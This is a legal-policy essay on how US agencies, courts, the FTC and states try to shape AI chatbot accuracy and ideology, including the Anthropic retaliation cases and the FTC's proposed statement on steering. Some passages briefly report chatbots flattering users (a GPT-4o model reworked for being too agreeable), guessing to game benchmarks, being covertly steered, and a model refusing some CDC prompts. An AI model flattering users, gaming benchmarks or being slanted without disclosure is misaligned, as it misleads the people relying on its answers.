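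Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that still objected in August, including to the principles (Will 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). About six weeks later, GSA issued the clause as a "deviation", a change to its buying rules that does not have to wait for formal rulemaking (Will 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The clause took effect on 19 October and included some changes that industry groups had requested (Robles 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). Some commenters on the drafts were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice (Will 2026, *'Hallelujah'*).

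The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, has its own policy. In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to develop benchmarks for "model objectivity" and use them as a main criterion when buying AI.

### Why a buyer has more freedom than a regulator

The First Amendment does not require government to be neutral when it speaks for itself. In Pleasant Grove City v. Summum (2009), a Utah city displayed a donated Ten Commandments monument in a park but refused one from a religious group, Summum. The Supreme Court sided with the city because the permanent monuments in its park were the city's own speech. By the same reasoning, the Social Security Administration may decide what the chatbot on its website tells people about their pensions, even though a private company built the model.

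Officials cannot turn private speech into government speech just by approving it. In Shurtleff v. Boston (2022), the city had let private groups raise hundreds of flags outside city hall before it refused a Christian one. The Court considered the history of the flagpole, who the public would think was speaking and how much the city had controlled the messages. It held that the flags were private speech and the refusal was viewpoint discrimination. Under this test, an agency's chatbot would probably count as government speech, but a vendor's public chatbot would not, because its users think they are hearing from Google or OpenAI. A federal certificate of truthfulness would not change that.

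A second group of cases concerns conditions on public money. In Rust v. Sullivan (1991), the Court upheld rules that stopped family-planning projects from using federal funds to counsel patients about abortion. The government had chosen to pay for one service and not another, and the organisations running the projects could still discuss abortion in a separate programme with other money.

The Supreme Court reached the opposite result in Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International (2013). Congress had offered money to fight HIV/AIDS abroad, but only to organisations with a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Several groups feared that adopting such a policy would make it harder to work with prostitutes, whom they were trying to protect from the disease. Chief Justice John Roberts distinguished conditions that define what a programme pays for from conditions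 that use the money to control speech outside it. The policy requirement was of the second kind, because a group could not oppose prostitution in its federal work and stay neutral in the rest. That made it an unconstitutional condition, which requires a recipient to give up a constitutional right to get a benefit.

These cases involved grants. The government should find it easier to defend conditions on a purchase, because the agency receives the product and has to deal with its faults. But a purchase is limited in scope, and a condition on speech unrelated to the product raises the same objection as the pledge.

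### Three clauses in one contract

Suppose the Department of Veterans Affairs buys a chatbot to answer questions about benefits. The department tests it on 1,000 questions from its own handbook, gives one point for a right answer, deducts three for a wrong one and sets a minimum score. The penalty gives the vendor an incentive to make the model abstain whenever its confidence is below 75%.

That clause is lawful because the department is choosing how its own service should treat veterans, who may lose money if the chatbot is wrong. The department could also require the chatbot to give its position on a disputed question, such as whether exposure to a certain chemical causes a certain illness. Even if that position is mistaken, the department can state it through its own chatbot, just as it can in a leaflet.

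Now suppose the contract requires every version of the model that the vendor sells to reach the same score. If chatbot answers are protected speech, this clause is probably an unconstitutional condition, because the department would be using a benefits contract to change the answers that students, journalists and everybody else get from the vendor's models. The department has a reason to test the model it is buying, but only a weak reason to control the others. It might argue that the versions share most of their training, so it cannot get a reliable model from a vendor that tolerates errors elsewhere. But vendors can and do make separate versions for government. Since March 2025 Anthropic has supplied dedicated models to national security agencies. When its ordinary commercial model refused some prompts from the CDC, Anthropic worked with the government to make it suitable for the agency's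 work.

The department could probably still consider the commercial model's test scores when comparing bids, because they are evidence of what it would be buying. That justification is weaker if officials mark a vendor down for answers about elections or vaccines when the chatbot will only discuss benefits.

Trump's order is unclear about whether it affects only the version of a model that the government buys. The contract terms apply to "the procured LLM", which suggests that a vendor may sell the government a compliant version and leave its other versions unchanged. But agencies may buy only models "developed in accordance with" the principles, and much of a model's development happens before the vendor splits it into versions. An agency that wanted to comply with Alliance for Open Society would follow the narrower reading.

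A third clause might ban specific ideas. In the order's introduction, Trump lists critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism as forms of DEI. The department can keep its own chatbot from promoting any of them, because the government can choose which views it expresses. A clause that demanded the same of every version of the model would be even harder to defend than a general accuracy requirement, because it would suppress one side of several political disputes.

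The ban is also in tension with truth-seeking. Psychologists disagree about how well tests of unconscious bias predict behaviour, so a truthful answer has to describe both the idea and the doubts about it. Trump's principles would allow that answer, because they forbid manipulating responses in favour of DEI but don't forbid mentioning it. They also let developers include ideological judgments that users can readily see. But his introduction treats the mere "incorporation" of these concepts as a problem, and a vendor worried about losing the contract might train its model to avoid them.

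### Punishing a vendor for what it says

A vendor might refuse a clause and publicly criticise it. Two federal courts have considered that combination, though the dispute was about military uses of AI, not accuracy.

In early 2026 the Department of War insisted that Anthropic let it use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic would not allow Claude to be used for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the refusal in a public statement on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth called the company a supply-chain risk and forbade military contractors to do any business with it.

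Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), she accepted that the department was free to choose another vendor. Courts give officials some leeway when they end or refuse a contract. Under *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a case about a Kansas rubbish collector who had criticised his county's board, courts weigh the contractor's right to speak against the government's interests as a customer. Lin thought the government had gone beyond a customer's powers by permanently banning Anthropic from working with any agency and trying to stop other companies from dealing with it even on civilian projects.

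She added that Anthropic would win even if the government deserved the leeway. Hegseth had attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and the memo justifying the designation cited its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Meanwhile, officials were still negotiating with Anthropic and told it a deal was very close, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

In September a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, rejected Anthropic's challenge to a related designation under a different statute. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the First Amendment part of the opinion. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for two of the three judges, agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected and that the exclusion had seriously harmed it. But he found that the advocacy had not caused the exclusion. Anthropic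 had argued for limits on AI since its founding, yet the department had awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million. Officials acted against the company only when it refused a contract term they considered essential. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the statute did not authorise the designation, so she did not address the First Amendment question.

Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the request was still pending in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the request because the full court has reversed panels that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

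Under either ruling, the Department of Veterans Affairs could drop a vendor that refused to meet its accuracy score, but it could not punish a vendor for publishing an article against Trump's order. The rulings differ over a vendor that does both. Lin made the government prove that it would have acted the same way without the public criticism, while Katsas relied on the order of events to conclude that the criticism made no difference. A vendor's case would be stronger if the penalty went far beyond the contract in dispute.

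Neither judge decided whether a developer's training choices are themselves speech. Guariglia (2026), in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, notes that Lin left open whether a company's choices about how people may use its technology are themselves protected. FIRE, EFF, the Cato Institute and two other groups, in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), had urged Lin to protect a developer's choices about a model's design. The question matters more for accuracy clauses than it did for Anthropic, because a vendor that quietly refuses to retrain its public model has made no public statement and would need a court to treat the training itself as expression.

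### Grants for research on accuracy and misinformation

Government can also promote accuracy by paying researchers to study it. It does not have to fund every subject equally, so it can support work on detecting hallucinations without funding other research. In National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley (1998), the Supreme Court upheld a law that told officials to consider "general standards of decency" when awarding arts grants. The Court also indicated that the result would be different if officials used the grants to penalise disfavoured viewpoints.

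Controlling what funded researchers publish is riskier. In 1991 a federal trial court struck down a publication restriction in a government contract for artificial heart research at Stanford University. The contract restricted the release of preliminary findings, partly because they might lead people to erroneous conclusions that endangered public health. The court distinguished Rust, decided months earlier. A grant for factuality research could therefore require researchers to build a fact-checker, but a term that let officials block a paper they considered misleading would probably fail.

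In April 2025 the National Science Foundation (NSF) stopped supporting research meant to combat "misinformation", "disinformation" or "malinformation" if others could use it to infringe Americans' free speech. It cited Trump's order on federal censorship, Executive Order 14149, and began by cancelling more than 400 grants, many of them on misinformation or diversity. The NSF was worried about what officials and platforms might do with the findings, as the plaintiffs in Missouri v. Biden had been. Studying false claims does not itself suppress them, and researchers' papers are protected speech.

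The NSF has wide discretion to stop funding a subject in future, but cancelling existing grants because of the views they express is harder to justify. In June 2025 Judge Lin ordered three agencies, including the NSF, to restore grants to researchers at the University of California. She found that cancelling grants because they promoted diversity was probably viewpoint discrimination, and an appeals court refused to suspend her order that August. But the same month, in a dispute over health research grants, the Supreme Court indicated that claims for cancelled grant money probably belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which mainly decides whether the government owes somebody money. A misinformation researcher might therefore have a good First Amendment argument and still struggle to find a court that could both hear it and restore the grant.

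### Whether an accuracy benchmark is different

The White House published its AI Action Plan on the day Trump signed the order on "woke" AI. In the plan, it told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. Companies use the framework voluntarily to identify and reduce the risks of their AI systems. The framework is government speech, so the administration may edit it, and developers have no right to block the changes.

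The deletion need not affect factuality training. In 2024 NIST published a companion document on generative AI that lists "confabulation", meaning confident false output, separately from "information integrity", which includes using AI to spread misinformation. NIST could drop the information integrity risk and still help developers measure confabulation.

The law does not draw a clear line between a benchmark and a study of misinformation. Both compare statements with an answer key, and publishing either one restricts nobody. They can also overlap. TruthfulQA, a well-known academic benchmark from 2021, has 817 questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions, including some about health, politics and conspiracy theories. A grant to extend it could count as factuality research or as an effort to combat misinformation, depending on how the applicant described it.

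In September 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated "inaccurate and misleading" narratives of the Chinese Communist Party four times as often as American models did. Somebody in government had to decide which narratives were inaccurate. The report was still lawful, because officials may publish their opinion of a model as long as they do not threaten its developer. Testing for a foreign party's propaganda was less controversial at home, but NIST could use the same method to count how often a model repeats the claims of an American political party.

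Vought's memo does not apply the two principles to benchmarks and standards that agencies develop for general use, so NIST can develop its own tests without having to show that they are ideologically neutral.

The legal status of a benchmark depends largely on what happens to a developer that scores badly. If NIST only publishes the score, customers can ignore it. An agency may also require a minimum score for a chatbot it buys. But if Congress made developers reach that score before releasing a model to the public, the benchmark would become a content-based rule, subject to strict scrutiny if the answers are protected speech. A voluntary standard can also gain legal force more gradually. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, gives companies a defence to some claims if they find a violation through an internal review and substantially comply with NIST's document on generative AI. When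 NIST edits the document, it changes what a company must do to use that defence.

A private benchmark raises none of these problems on its own. When Artificial Analysis penalises guessing, it expresses an opinion about what makes a good model, and a developer that disagrees can publicise a different test.

### Reliable public tools and shared models

The practical case for Trump's truth-seeking principle is strong. People act on what a government chatbot tells them, and they often can't get the service elsewhere. New York City's chatbot for business owners gave false legal advice after its launch in 2023, including that employers could take a share of their workers' tips. An agency needs to be able to reject a model like that, which requires judging whether its answers are true. The disclosures in Vought's memo also help buyers discover weaknesses that vendors might prefer not to advertise.

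The case against it is that an official view of truth could spread from the agency's chatbot to everyone else's. Developers save money by training one large model and adapting it for different customers, so if the government objects to an answer, a vendor may find it cheaper to change the shared model than to maintain a separate one. GSA's June draft extended this influence down the supply chain. Jenner & Block warn that contractors would have to ensure compliance by AI companies that have no government contract themselves and may not know they are supporting one.

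Trump evidently hoped for some of this. At the signing, he encouraged "all American companies to join us in rejecting poisonous Marxism in our technology", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). That was lawful persuasion because he attached no threat, though companies hoping for federal contracts had an obvious reason to listen. The Federal Trade Commission has since extended similar ideas to the private market, where the government is not the customer.

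If a vendor changes its public model only to save money, the change is a private choice and the First Amendment does not apply. The public would still lose the old answers, and hardly anyone could sue, as with jawboning. The vendor could sue if a contract expressly controlled its other models, but it might prefer to keep the contract.

Agencies could reduce this risk by limiting each clause to the delivered model, testing that model on questions from the agency's own work and stating the penalty for errors in advance. A vendor could then meet the standard with a separate version and know when it had done so. "Ideological neutrality" is harder to limit this way because there is no set of correct answers to test against. A later president could keep the contract terms but replace "DEI" with other dogmas, and vendors would again have to decide whether to retrain one version of their models or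 all of them.

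## The FTC and Missouri: deception law applied to chatbot answers

Officials can use consumer-protection law to act on behalf of chatbot users even when the government is not buying the chatbot. The law forbids businesses to deceive the public about what they sell, and some officials now argue that a chatbot's slanted answers can violate it. Missouri's attorney general made this argument in July 2025 about answers to a question on antisemitism. A year later, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a national policy based on a similar idea.

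### Missouri's letters about a presidential ranking

On 9 July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, wrote to Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI about a test of six chatbots. The tester had asked each one to rank the last five presidents from best to worst on antisemitism, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI had put Donald Trump last. Bailey thought ranking Trump last ignored plain facts, such as the Abraham Accords between Israel and several Arab states and Trump's decision to move the US embassy in Israel to Jerusalem. Bailey wrote to Microsoft even though its chatbot, Copilot, had apparently refused to rank anyone.

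Bailey gave the companies 30 days to explain themselves and hand over internal records on how their chatbots select or suppress information. He cited the Missouri Merchandising Practices Act, which forbids deception in selling or advertising goods and services. He argued that the companies presented their chatbots as neutral sources of fact, so they deceived Missouri users if the chatbots had a built-in slant. He also suggested that the companies might lose their protection under Section 230.

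The weakness of this theory is that a ranking of presidents is an opinion. Anyone who ranks them has to decide how much weight to give an embassy move compared with, say, a president's remarks about Jewish voters, and no test can show that those weights are wrong. In Milkovich v. Lorain Journal (1990), a libel case, the Supreme Court said that a statement on a matter of public concern must be provably false before a media defendant can be liable for it. A federal court in Oklahoma applied similar reasoning to software in Search King v. Google (2003). Google had lowered a company's position in its search results, and the court held that such rankings are opinions about which websites matter.

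Bailey would have had a better case if a chatbot had denied that Trump moved the embassy, or if a company had trained its model to favour a party after advertising that it never does this. But his evidence of a slant was the ranking itself.

The letters also resemble the jawboning that Missouri was fighting in court at the time. Bailey could sue all four companies, named the law he might use, and hinted that they could lose a valuable legal protection. Under NRA v. Vullo, a court would consider all of these facts in deciding whether he had made a threat.

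### Investigations used as pressure

The letters do not appear to have led to a lawsuit, but courts have ruled on similar demands. In November 2023 Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors the press, reported that Elon Musk's social network X had placed advertisements beside pro-Nazi posts. The attorneys general of Texas and Missouri responded by demanding documents, and Media Matters won injunctions against both, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker. MediaPost's *Court Upholds Block On Texas AG's Probe Of Media Matters* reports that a federal appeals court upheld the injunction against the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, citing "uncontested evidence" that he had a retaliatory motive.

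The FTC sent Media Matters its own demand in 2025, seeking all communications about requests to label content as misinformation and the data and code behind the group's studies of online advertising (D.C. Circuit, 2025). Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the demand that August, finding that it was probably retaliation for the article about X (MediaPost's *FTC Media Matters Probe Likely Violates 1st Amendment, Judge Says*). In October the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to leave her order in place (MediaPost's *Court Preserves Block On FTC Probe Of Media Matters*). Media Matters has since announced a "complete and total victory" over the agency.

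Under these rulings, an investigation can violate the First Amendment even if it never leads to a fine. Answering a demand costs money, and an organisation that expects another demand may avoid the subject. The target has to show that the official acted because of its protected speech. If the official wrote to complain about a chatbot's answer, as Bailey did, an AI developer could easily show that the answer prompted the investigation. The parties would then dispute whether the answer was protected speech, a question Judge Conway left open in Garcia.

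NewsGuard's lawsuit shows how hard it can be to get a remedy. NewsGuard rates news sites for reliability, a judgment like those developers make when choosing training data. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, had accused it of organising advertising boycotts to censor conservative media. NewsGuard (2026) quotes him as saying in April 2025 that the FTC would use its "coercive power" to make online publishers "Do what we say". The next month the FTC demanded records covering nearly all of NewsGuard's work, and the company handed over more than 41,000 pages.

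The FTC also restricted NewsGuard's customers. When it approved a merger between the advertising companies Omnicom and Interpublic, it imposed a condition that effectively stops the merged company from using NewsGuard's ratings. The first draft did not include this condition. R Street Institute's *A First Amendment Win* reports that Newsmax, a conservative outlet with a low rating, had asked the FTC to make its restrictions cover NewsGuard.

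NewsGuard sued in February 2026. In April the FTC withdrew its demand for records, saying that a settlement with three more advertising companies had made it unnecessary. The settlement bars those companies from directing clients' money according to views on "the veracity of news reporting" unless a client explicitly asks. Judge Dabney Friedrich then refused to block the FTC because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm (U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*). NewsGuard appealed, and the appeal judges also questioned its lawyer about harm, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. They do not appear to have ruled yet.

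Withdrawing the demand did not restore NewsGuard's lost customers. The settlement is also hard to reconcile with the policy the FTC proposed three months later. After stopping advertising companies from acting on their own judgments about accuracy, the agency wanted AI companies to put more weight on accuracy.

### How an ordinary deception case works

The FTC's authority over both kinds of company comes from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. Under a policy the FTC adopted in 1983, its Deception Statement, a practice is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

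- the company made a representation, left something out or did something likely to mislead
- a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances would be misled
- the point was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what the consumer bought or did.

Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. The FTC said that independent testing found it 53% accurate on general writing, about as good as a coin toss, because the developer had trained the underlying model only on academic texts. In August 2025 the FTC finalised an order forbidding Workado to make such claims without reliable evidence.

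The FTC did not have to take a side in any public dispute, because a tester can give the detector texts of known origin and count its mistakes. The order also let Workado keep selling the detector unchanged, at 53% accuracy, as long as it didn't advertise a higher figure. The FTC has brought similar cases over claims that a chatbot could replace a lawyer and over exaggerated claims about facial recognition and weapons scanners.

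An AI developer that advertised a hallucination rate of 4% when its own tests found 40% would be in Workado's position. Most chatbot advertising is vaguer. Deception law generally doesn't cover puffery, which means boasts that ordinary customers don't take literally. "Meet your thinking partner" is probably puffery.

### The FTC's proposed statement, step by step

The new policy began with Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on 11 December 2025 to promote a single national policy on AI in place of differing state rules. In section 7, he told the FTC to explain when the FTC Act overrides state laws that require "alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models". The FTC had not yet established that altering a model's outputs was deceptive when he signed the order.

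The order's 90-day deadline passed in March 2026. On 1 July the FTC (2026) announced a proposed statement, which its commissioners had approved 2–0. The comment period for the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) closed on 31 July. The Federal Register still listed the statement as a proposal at the end of August, and the FTC does not appear to have issued a final version since.

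The FTC starts with the companies' marketing, quoting xAI calling Grok a "truth-seeking AI companion" and Anthropic describing Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure". It concludes from such claims that AI companies have promised, explicitly or implicitly, "the best output possible given technological and resource constraints".

It then argues that consumers rely on this promise. Its main evidence is a *Forbes* article reporting that 91% of users do not fact-check AI answers.

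Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* quotes the FTC's view that companies probably deceive users if they steer a model's outputs "toward unexpected objectives" without adequate disclosure. The company's motive makes no difference, so a developer that steers to protect its reputation or obey a state law is as liable as one with a political agenda.

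IAPP's *A view from DC* quotes the FTC as acknowledging that users expect a balance of accuracy, clarity, brevity and other aims, and may even ask for something inaccurate, such as fiction. The FTC is concerned about hidden aims, such as when a developer secretly trains a model to distort factual answers to correct what the developer sees as "historical injustices".

A company can avoid liability by disclosing the aim, but a sentence in the terms of service is not enough. The further an aim departs from what users expect, the more "persistent and prominent" the notice must be.

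The FTC does not count hallucinations as steering if they result from the limits of the technology. It also exempts refusals to produce unprotected material, such as obscenity, and restrictions imposed for cybersecurity.

Hallucination is harder to distinguish from steering than the FTC suggests. A developer that rewards guessing to raise its model's benchmark ranking has chosen a goal that users probably don't expect, and the model gives more false answers as a result. Training on users' ratings raises the same problem when it teaches a model to flatter. OpenAI reworked its GPT-4o model after deciding that it had become too agreeable. Neither kind of steering is political, but both could mislead more people than the ideological steering in the FTC's examples.

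### Colorado's AI Act and the claim that federal law overrides it

The last step concerns state law, mainly Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which required companies to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" when they used AI for important decisions such as hiring and lending. The FTC argues that a company might distort accurate outputs to avoid uneven results between racial or other groups, and then hide the loss of accuracy from customers. The FTC says a state law that requires a company to deceive its customers "obviously conflicts" with Section 5 and is preempted, meaning that federal law overrides it.

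*Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that Colorado had already repealed the rules the FTC was most worried about. The replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, takes effect on 1 January 2027. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* describes the bill's new disclosure rules and consumer rights for automated decisions. The FTC mentioned the replacement, but the agency's argument fits the original ban much better.

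The argument also assumes that reducing bias makes a system less accurate. NCLC's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, from a group of consumer lawyers, says this is false and contradicts more than a decade of research. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026), writing with eight other groups, adds that bias is itself a source of inaccurate outputs. Suppose a bank used to reject good borrowers from one neighbourhood. A model trained on its past decisions would learn to reject them too, and correcting the bias would make the model better at predicting who repays. In other cases reducing bias does lower accuracy, because equalising the results for two groups can mean ignoring information that predicts repayment, so neither the FTC nor its critics can settle the question for every system at once.

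Even if a trade-off exists, the claim of preemption is weak. One ground for preemption is that a company cannot obey both federal and state law. In PLIVA v. Mensing (2011), federal rules stopped makers of generic drugs from changing their labels on their own, so state courts could not hold them liable for failing to add warnings. Here, a company could obey both by following Colorado's law and telling its customers what it had done, because the FTC says that adequate disclosure prevents deception. Bilal Sayyed, who directed the FTC's policy office from 2018 to 2021, makes this point in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026).

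The other ground is that the state law obstructs what Congress intended. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research centre that is often sceptical of regulation, finds this equally unconvincing because Congress has let state consumer laws operate alongside the FTC Act for decades. ICLE knows of no state AI law that makes it impossible to comply with Section 5. A policy statement could not override a state law in any case, because it only explains how the agency reads its own statute. To impose binding duties on a whole industry, the FTC would have to go through a slow rulemaking process with hearings and court review.

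The First Amendment is a more promising argument against laws like Colorado's original Act. Musk's company xAI used it in its lawsuit against the Act, objecting that the state would force it to change what Grok says. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites xAI's argument that it trained Grok to seek "objective truth" and state facts without regard to their political effects. Cato treats such training choices as expression, which a state may not override because it dislikes the results. The Act's repeal may have left little of the original dispute for a court to decide.

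xAI's claim seems strongest for a chatbot that discusses discrimination and weakest for software that only sorts loan applications. A rejected application affects somebody's life in the way an ordinary business decision does, and a company cannot usually defend discrimination by calling the decision speech.

### The main objections and the best replies

Little of the commenters' criticism concerned the FTC's power to police false advertising for AI. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF asked the agency to withdraw the statement but praised the Workado case as "meaningful consumer protection work". Free Press (2026), a media advocacy group, also distinguished false product claims from supposedly ideological speech. Cato agreed with the FTC that state laws like Colorado's threaten free speech, and ICLE shared the agency's preference for uniform national rules. But both opposed the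 FTC's theory of deception, mostly for the same reasons as groups that usually favour more regulation.

Many critics, including ZwillGen, argued that there is no neutral model for a developer to depart from. Sayyed observed that many requests, such as one for marriage advice, have no best answer.

The best reply is that deception law compares what a company promised with what it did, so it doesn't need a neutral model. If a developer promises that its model uses only the sources it cites, an investigator can check the claim without knowing what a perfect model would output. This reply works only for specific promises, and Sayyed would limit the statement to them. The FTC attributes a general promise of "the best output possible" to the whole industry, and to enforce that promise it would have to decide what the best output was.

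The charge of viewpoint discrimination rests largely on the examples the FTC chose. They mention "equity", "historical injustices" and "left-wing ideology", and the exceptions cover aims the administration approves of. CyberScoop counted more than half a dozen mentions of Anthropic in the footnotes, many framed as examples of ideological bias. It found no mention of Musk's interventions in Grok, although he has publicly admitted intervening when its answers upset him. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF also point to Trump's earlier order on "woke" AI, which named the ideas he disliked. They warn that a future FTC could use the same power over answers about climate science or vaccines.

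The FTC could reply that its central rule is neutral because the proposal's examples don't limit it, and a developer that secretly trained its model to flatter Trump would also be steering it toward an unexpected objective. But R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul would still forbid the FTC to pursue only left-wing deception. The FTC could answer much of this objection by rewriting the examples and bringing cases against steering in both political directions. As the proposal stands, a court would have good reason to suspect the agency's motives.

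Other critics focused on the disclosure. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF describe it as a forced confession, because a company would have to announce that it had put ideology ahead of accuracy. They cite National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC (2015), in which an appeals court objected to making a company condemn itself in public. The court struck down a rule that required companies to state that their products had not been found "DRC conflict free", meaning free of minerals that finance armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

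The FTC has a fairly good reply here. It prescribed no wording, and a company that dislikes disclosure can stop making the promise. Sayyed thinks the FTC could remove the problem by expressly accepting any accurate, factual description of a model's aims in the company's own words. Without that assurance, companies have to guess what will satisfy the agency. A developer might write that its model "presents historical events with attention to those they harmed", and the FTC could find the notice inadequate because it did not admit a loss of accuracy. The lenient *Zauderer* standard would not cover a demand that a company adopt one side's description of a political dispute.

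Critics also pointed out that the FTC offered almost no evidence of what consumers believe. People who don't check a chatbot's answers are relying on it, but that doesn't show how they think the company trained it. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) objects that the agency identified no false advertisement or deceived consumer. According to Sayyed, the claim that companies secretly train models to distort facts comes from a single Fox News story about an Anthropic employee's remarks. ICLE adds that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and others all warn users that answers may be wrong.

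The warnings are weaker evidence than ICLE suggests. "Claude can make mistakes" warns users about errors, but not about a developer that slants answers on purpose. The FTC can also sometimes infer an implied promise from an advertisement alone. In Kraft v. FTC (1992), the company had advertised that each slice of its cheese contained five ounces of milk. An appeals court let the FTC conclude, without a survey, that customers would expect the calcium in five ounces of milk. About 30% of that calcium was lost in processing. But the case concerned one company's advertisements and a measurable nutrient, so it does not justify reading the same promise into a whole industry's slogans, especially when "truth-seeking" and "safe, accurate, and secure" are different promises. The FTC could use its power to demand information from companies about what each one claims and how its customers understand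 those claims.

News slogans raise a similar problem. Fox News used to call itself "Fair & Balanced", and *The New York Times* still promises "All the News That's Fit to Print". Cato asks whether the FTC could sue either outlet for coverage that fell short of its slogan. The FTC's theory seems to allow such suits, and the agency has already moved in that direction. In February 2026 it warned Apple that the selection of articles in Apple News might deceive users.

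Cato also gives an example of how the statement could discourage safety measures. After the Trump administration blocked Anthropic's Fable 5 model over security concerns, the company rereleased it with filters that send some questions to less capable models. Cato says this would count as steering users away from what they asked for. The FTC's exception for cybersecurity would probably cover some of those filters, but a filter on questions about biological weapons might need a disclosure. Sayyed argues that the FTC should either require disclosure of all hidden aims or show that consumers expect some of them and not others.

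A proposed statement can affect developers even if the FTC never sues. A cautious company might remove an answer the agency could call ideological, or stop publicly describing its aims because it fears someone will compare those aims with its advertisements. ICLE warns that broad deception rules could leave consumers with less information. Companies would also struggle to challenge the statement directly, because courts often refuse to review non-binding guidance before an agency enforces it.

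### Testing the statement on two developers

Suppose a developer advertises a chatbot, AccuBot, with the line "We train AccuBot only for factual accuracy, on every subject." Internally, the developer instructs the people who rate answers to mark down any mention of evidence that minimum-wage increases reduce employment. Economists disagree about how large that effect is, and AccuBot's users see only one side.

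The FTC could win this case under ordinary deception law. The developer made a specific claim about its training and knew that the claim was false. The rating instructions prove this, so no one has to decide how minimum wages affect employment. The case would be equally strong if the instructions suppressed evidence for the opposite view. Even if AccuBot's answers are protected speech, the First Amendment wouldn't bar the case, because it doesn't protect misleading advertising.

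The remedy would still matter. The FTC could order the developer to stop making the claim, as it did with Workado. If it ordered the developer to retrain AccuBot to give a particular account of minimum wages, it would control the answers themselves.

Suppose another developer sells Chapel, a chatbot trained to answer moral questions according to Catholic teaching, and discloses this at the top of every conversation. Some users will think Chapel's answers about divorce or contraception are wrong, but the developer has not deceived them about its purpose. The FTC's disclosure rule protects the developer, and if Chapel's answers are speech, so does the First Amendment. The developer would be at greater risk if it explained Chapel's purpose only in a long document on its website, because the FTC could say the notice was not prominent enough.

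Most developers present a less clear-cut case than either of these. They use vague slogans, train for accuracy along with several other aims, and publish long guidelines that few customers read.

| Developer | Ordinary deception law | FTC's proposed statement | First Amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AccuBot promises accuracy and secretly trains against it | Strong case | Deceptive | Does not protect the false advertisement |
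| Chapel openly trains for another aim | No case | Lawful if the notice is prominent enough | Protects the choice, if answers are speech |
| A typical developer uses vague slogans and has several aims | Weak case without evidence of what customers believed | Possibly deceptive, depending on which aims the FTC calls unexpected | Serious objection to the FTC's choice of aims |

The statement adds little to the FTC's power over AccuBot, and it leaves Chapel free to continue. It would mainly affect typical developers. For them, the FTC would have to infer a promise from slogans and then decide which of the developer's aims customers did not expect. If the FTC based that decision on the politics of the answers, it would be suppressing speech it considered false or biased.

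The four companies that received Bailey's letters are typical developers in this sense. Their records might have revealed an instruction like AccuBot's, which would have supported a deception case if it contradicted something they had told customers. Without such a contradiction, Missouri's only complaint was that it disagreed with the ranking.

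## Bans on election deepfakes and on medical misinformation

Deception law depends on what a company led its customers to expect, but a legislature can also forbid false content directly. Several states have tried this with laws limited to one subject. California and Minnesota banned deceptive election deepfakes, which are realistic recordings faked with software, usually AI. California also let its medical boards discipline doctors for COVID-19 misinformation. A law against false statements by AI models would resemble these bans but cover every subject.

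### California's two deepfake laws

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes satirical political videos, posted a mock campaign advertisement in which an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". He labelled it a parody, but Elon Musk shared it without saying so. Governor Gavin Newsom said the video should be illegal, and on 17 September he signed two bills. Kohls sued minutes later, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), an account by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

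The first law, AB 2839, banned people from distributing certain deepfakes around an election. It covered digitally altered audio or video that a reasonable person would take for authentic, if it falsely showed a candidate doing or saying something and was "reasonably likely" to harm the candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. It also covered fakes likely to undermine confidence in the election result. Anyone who received such a fake could sue, and parody was exempt only if it carried a disclaimer.

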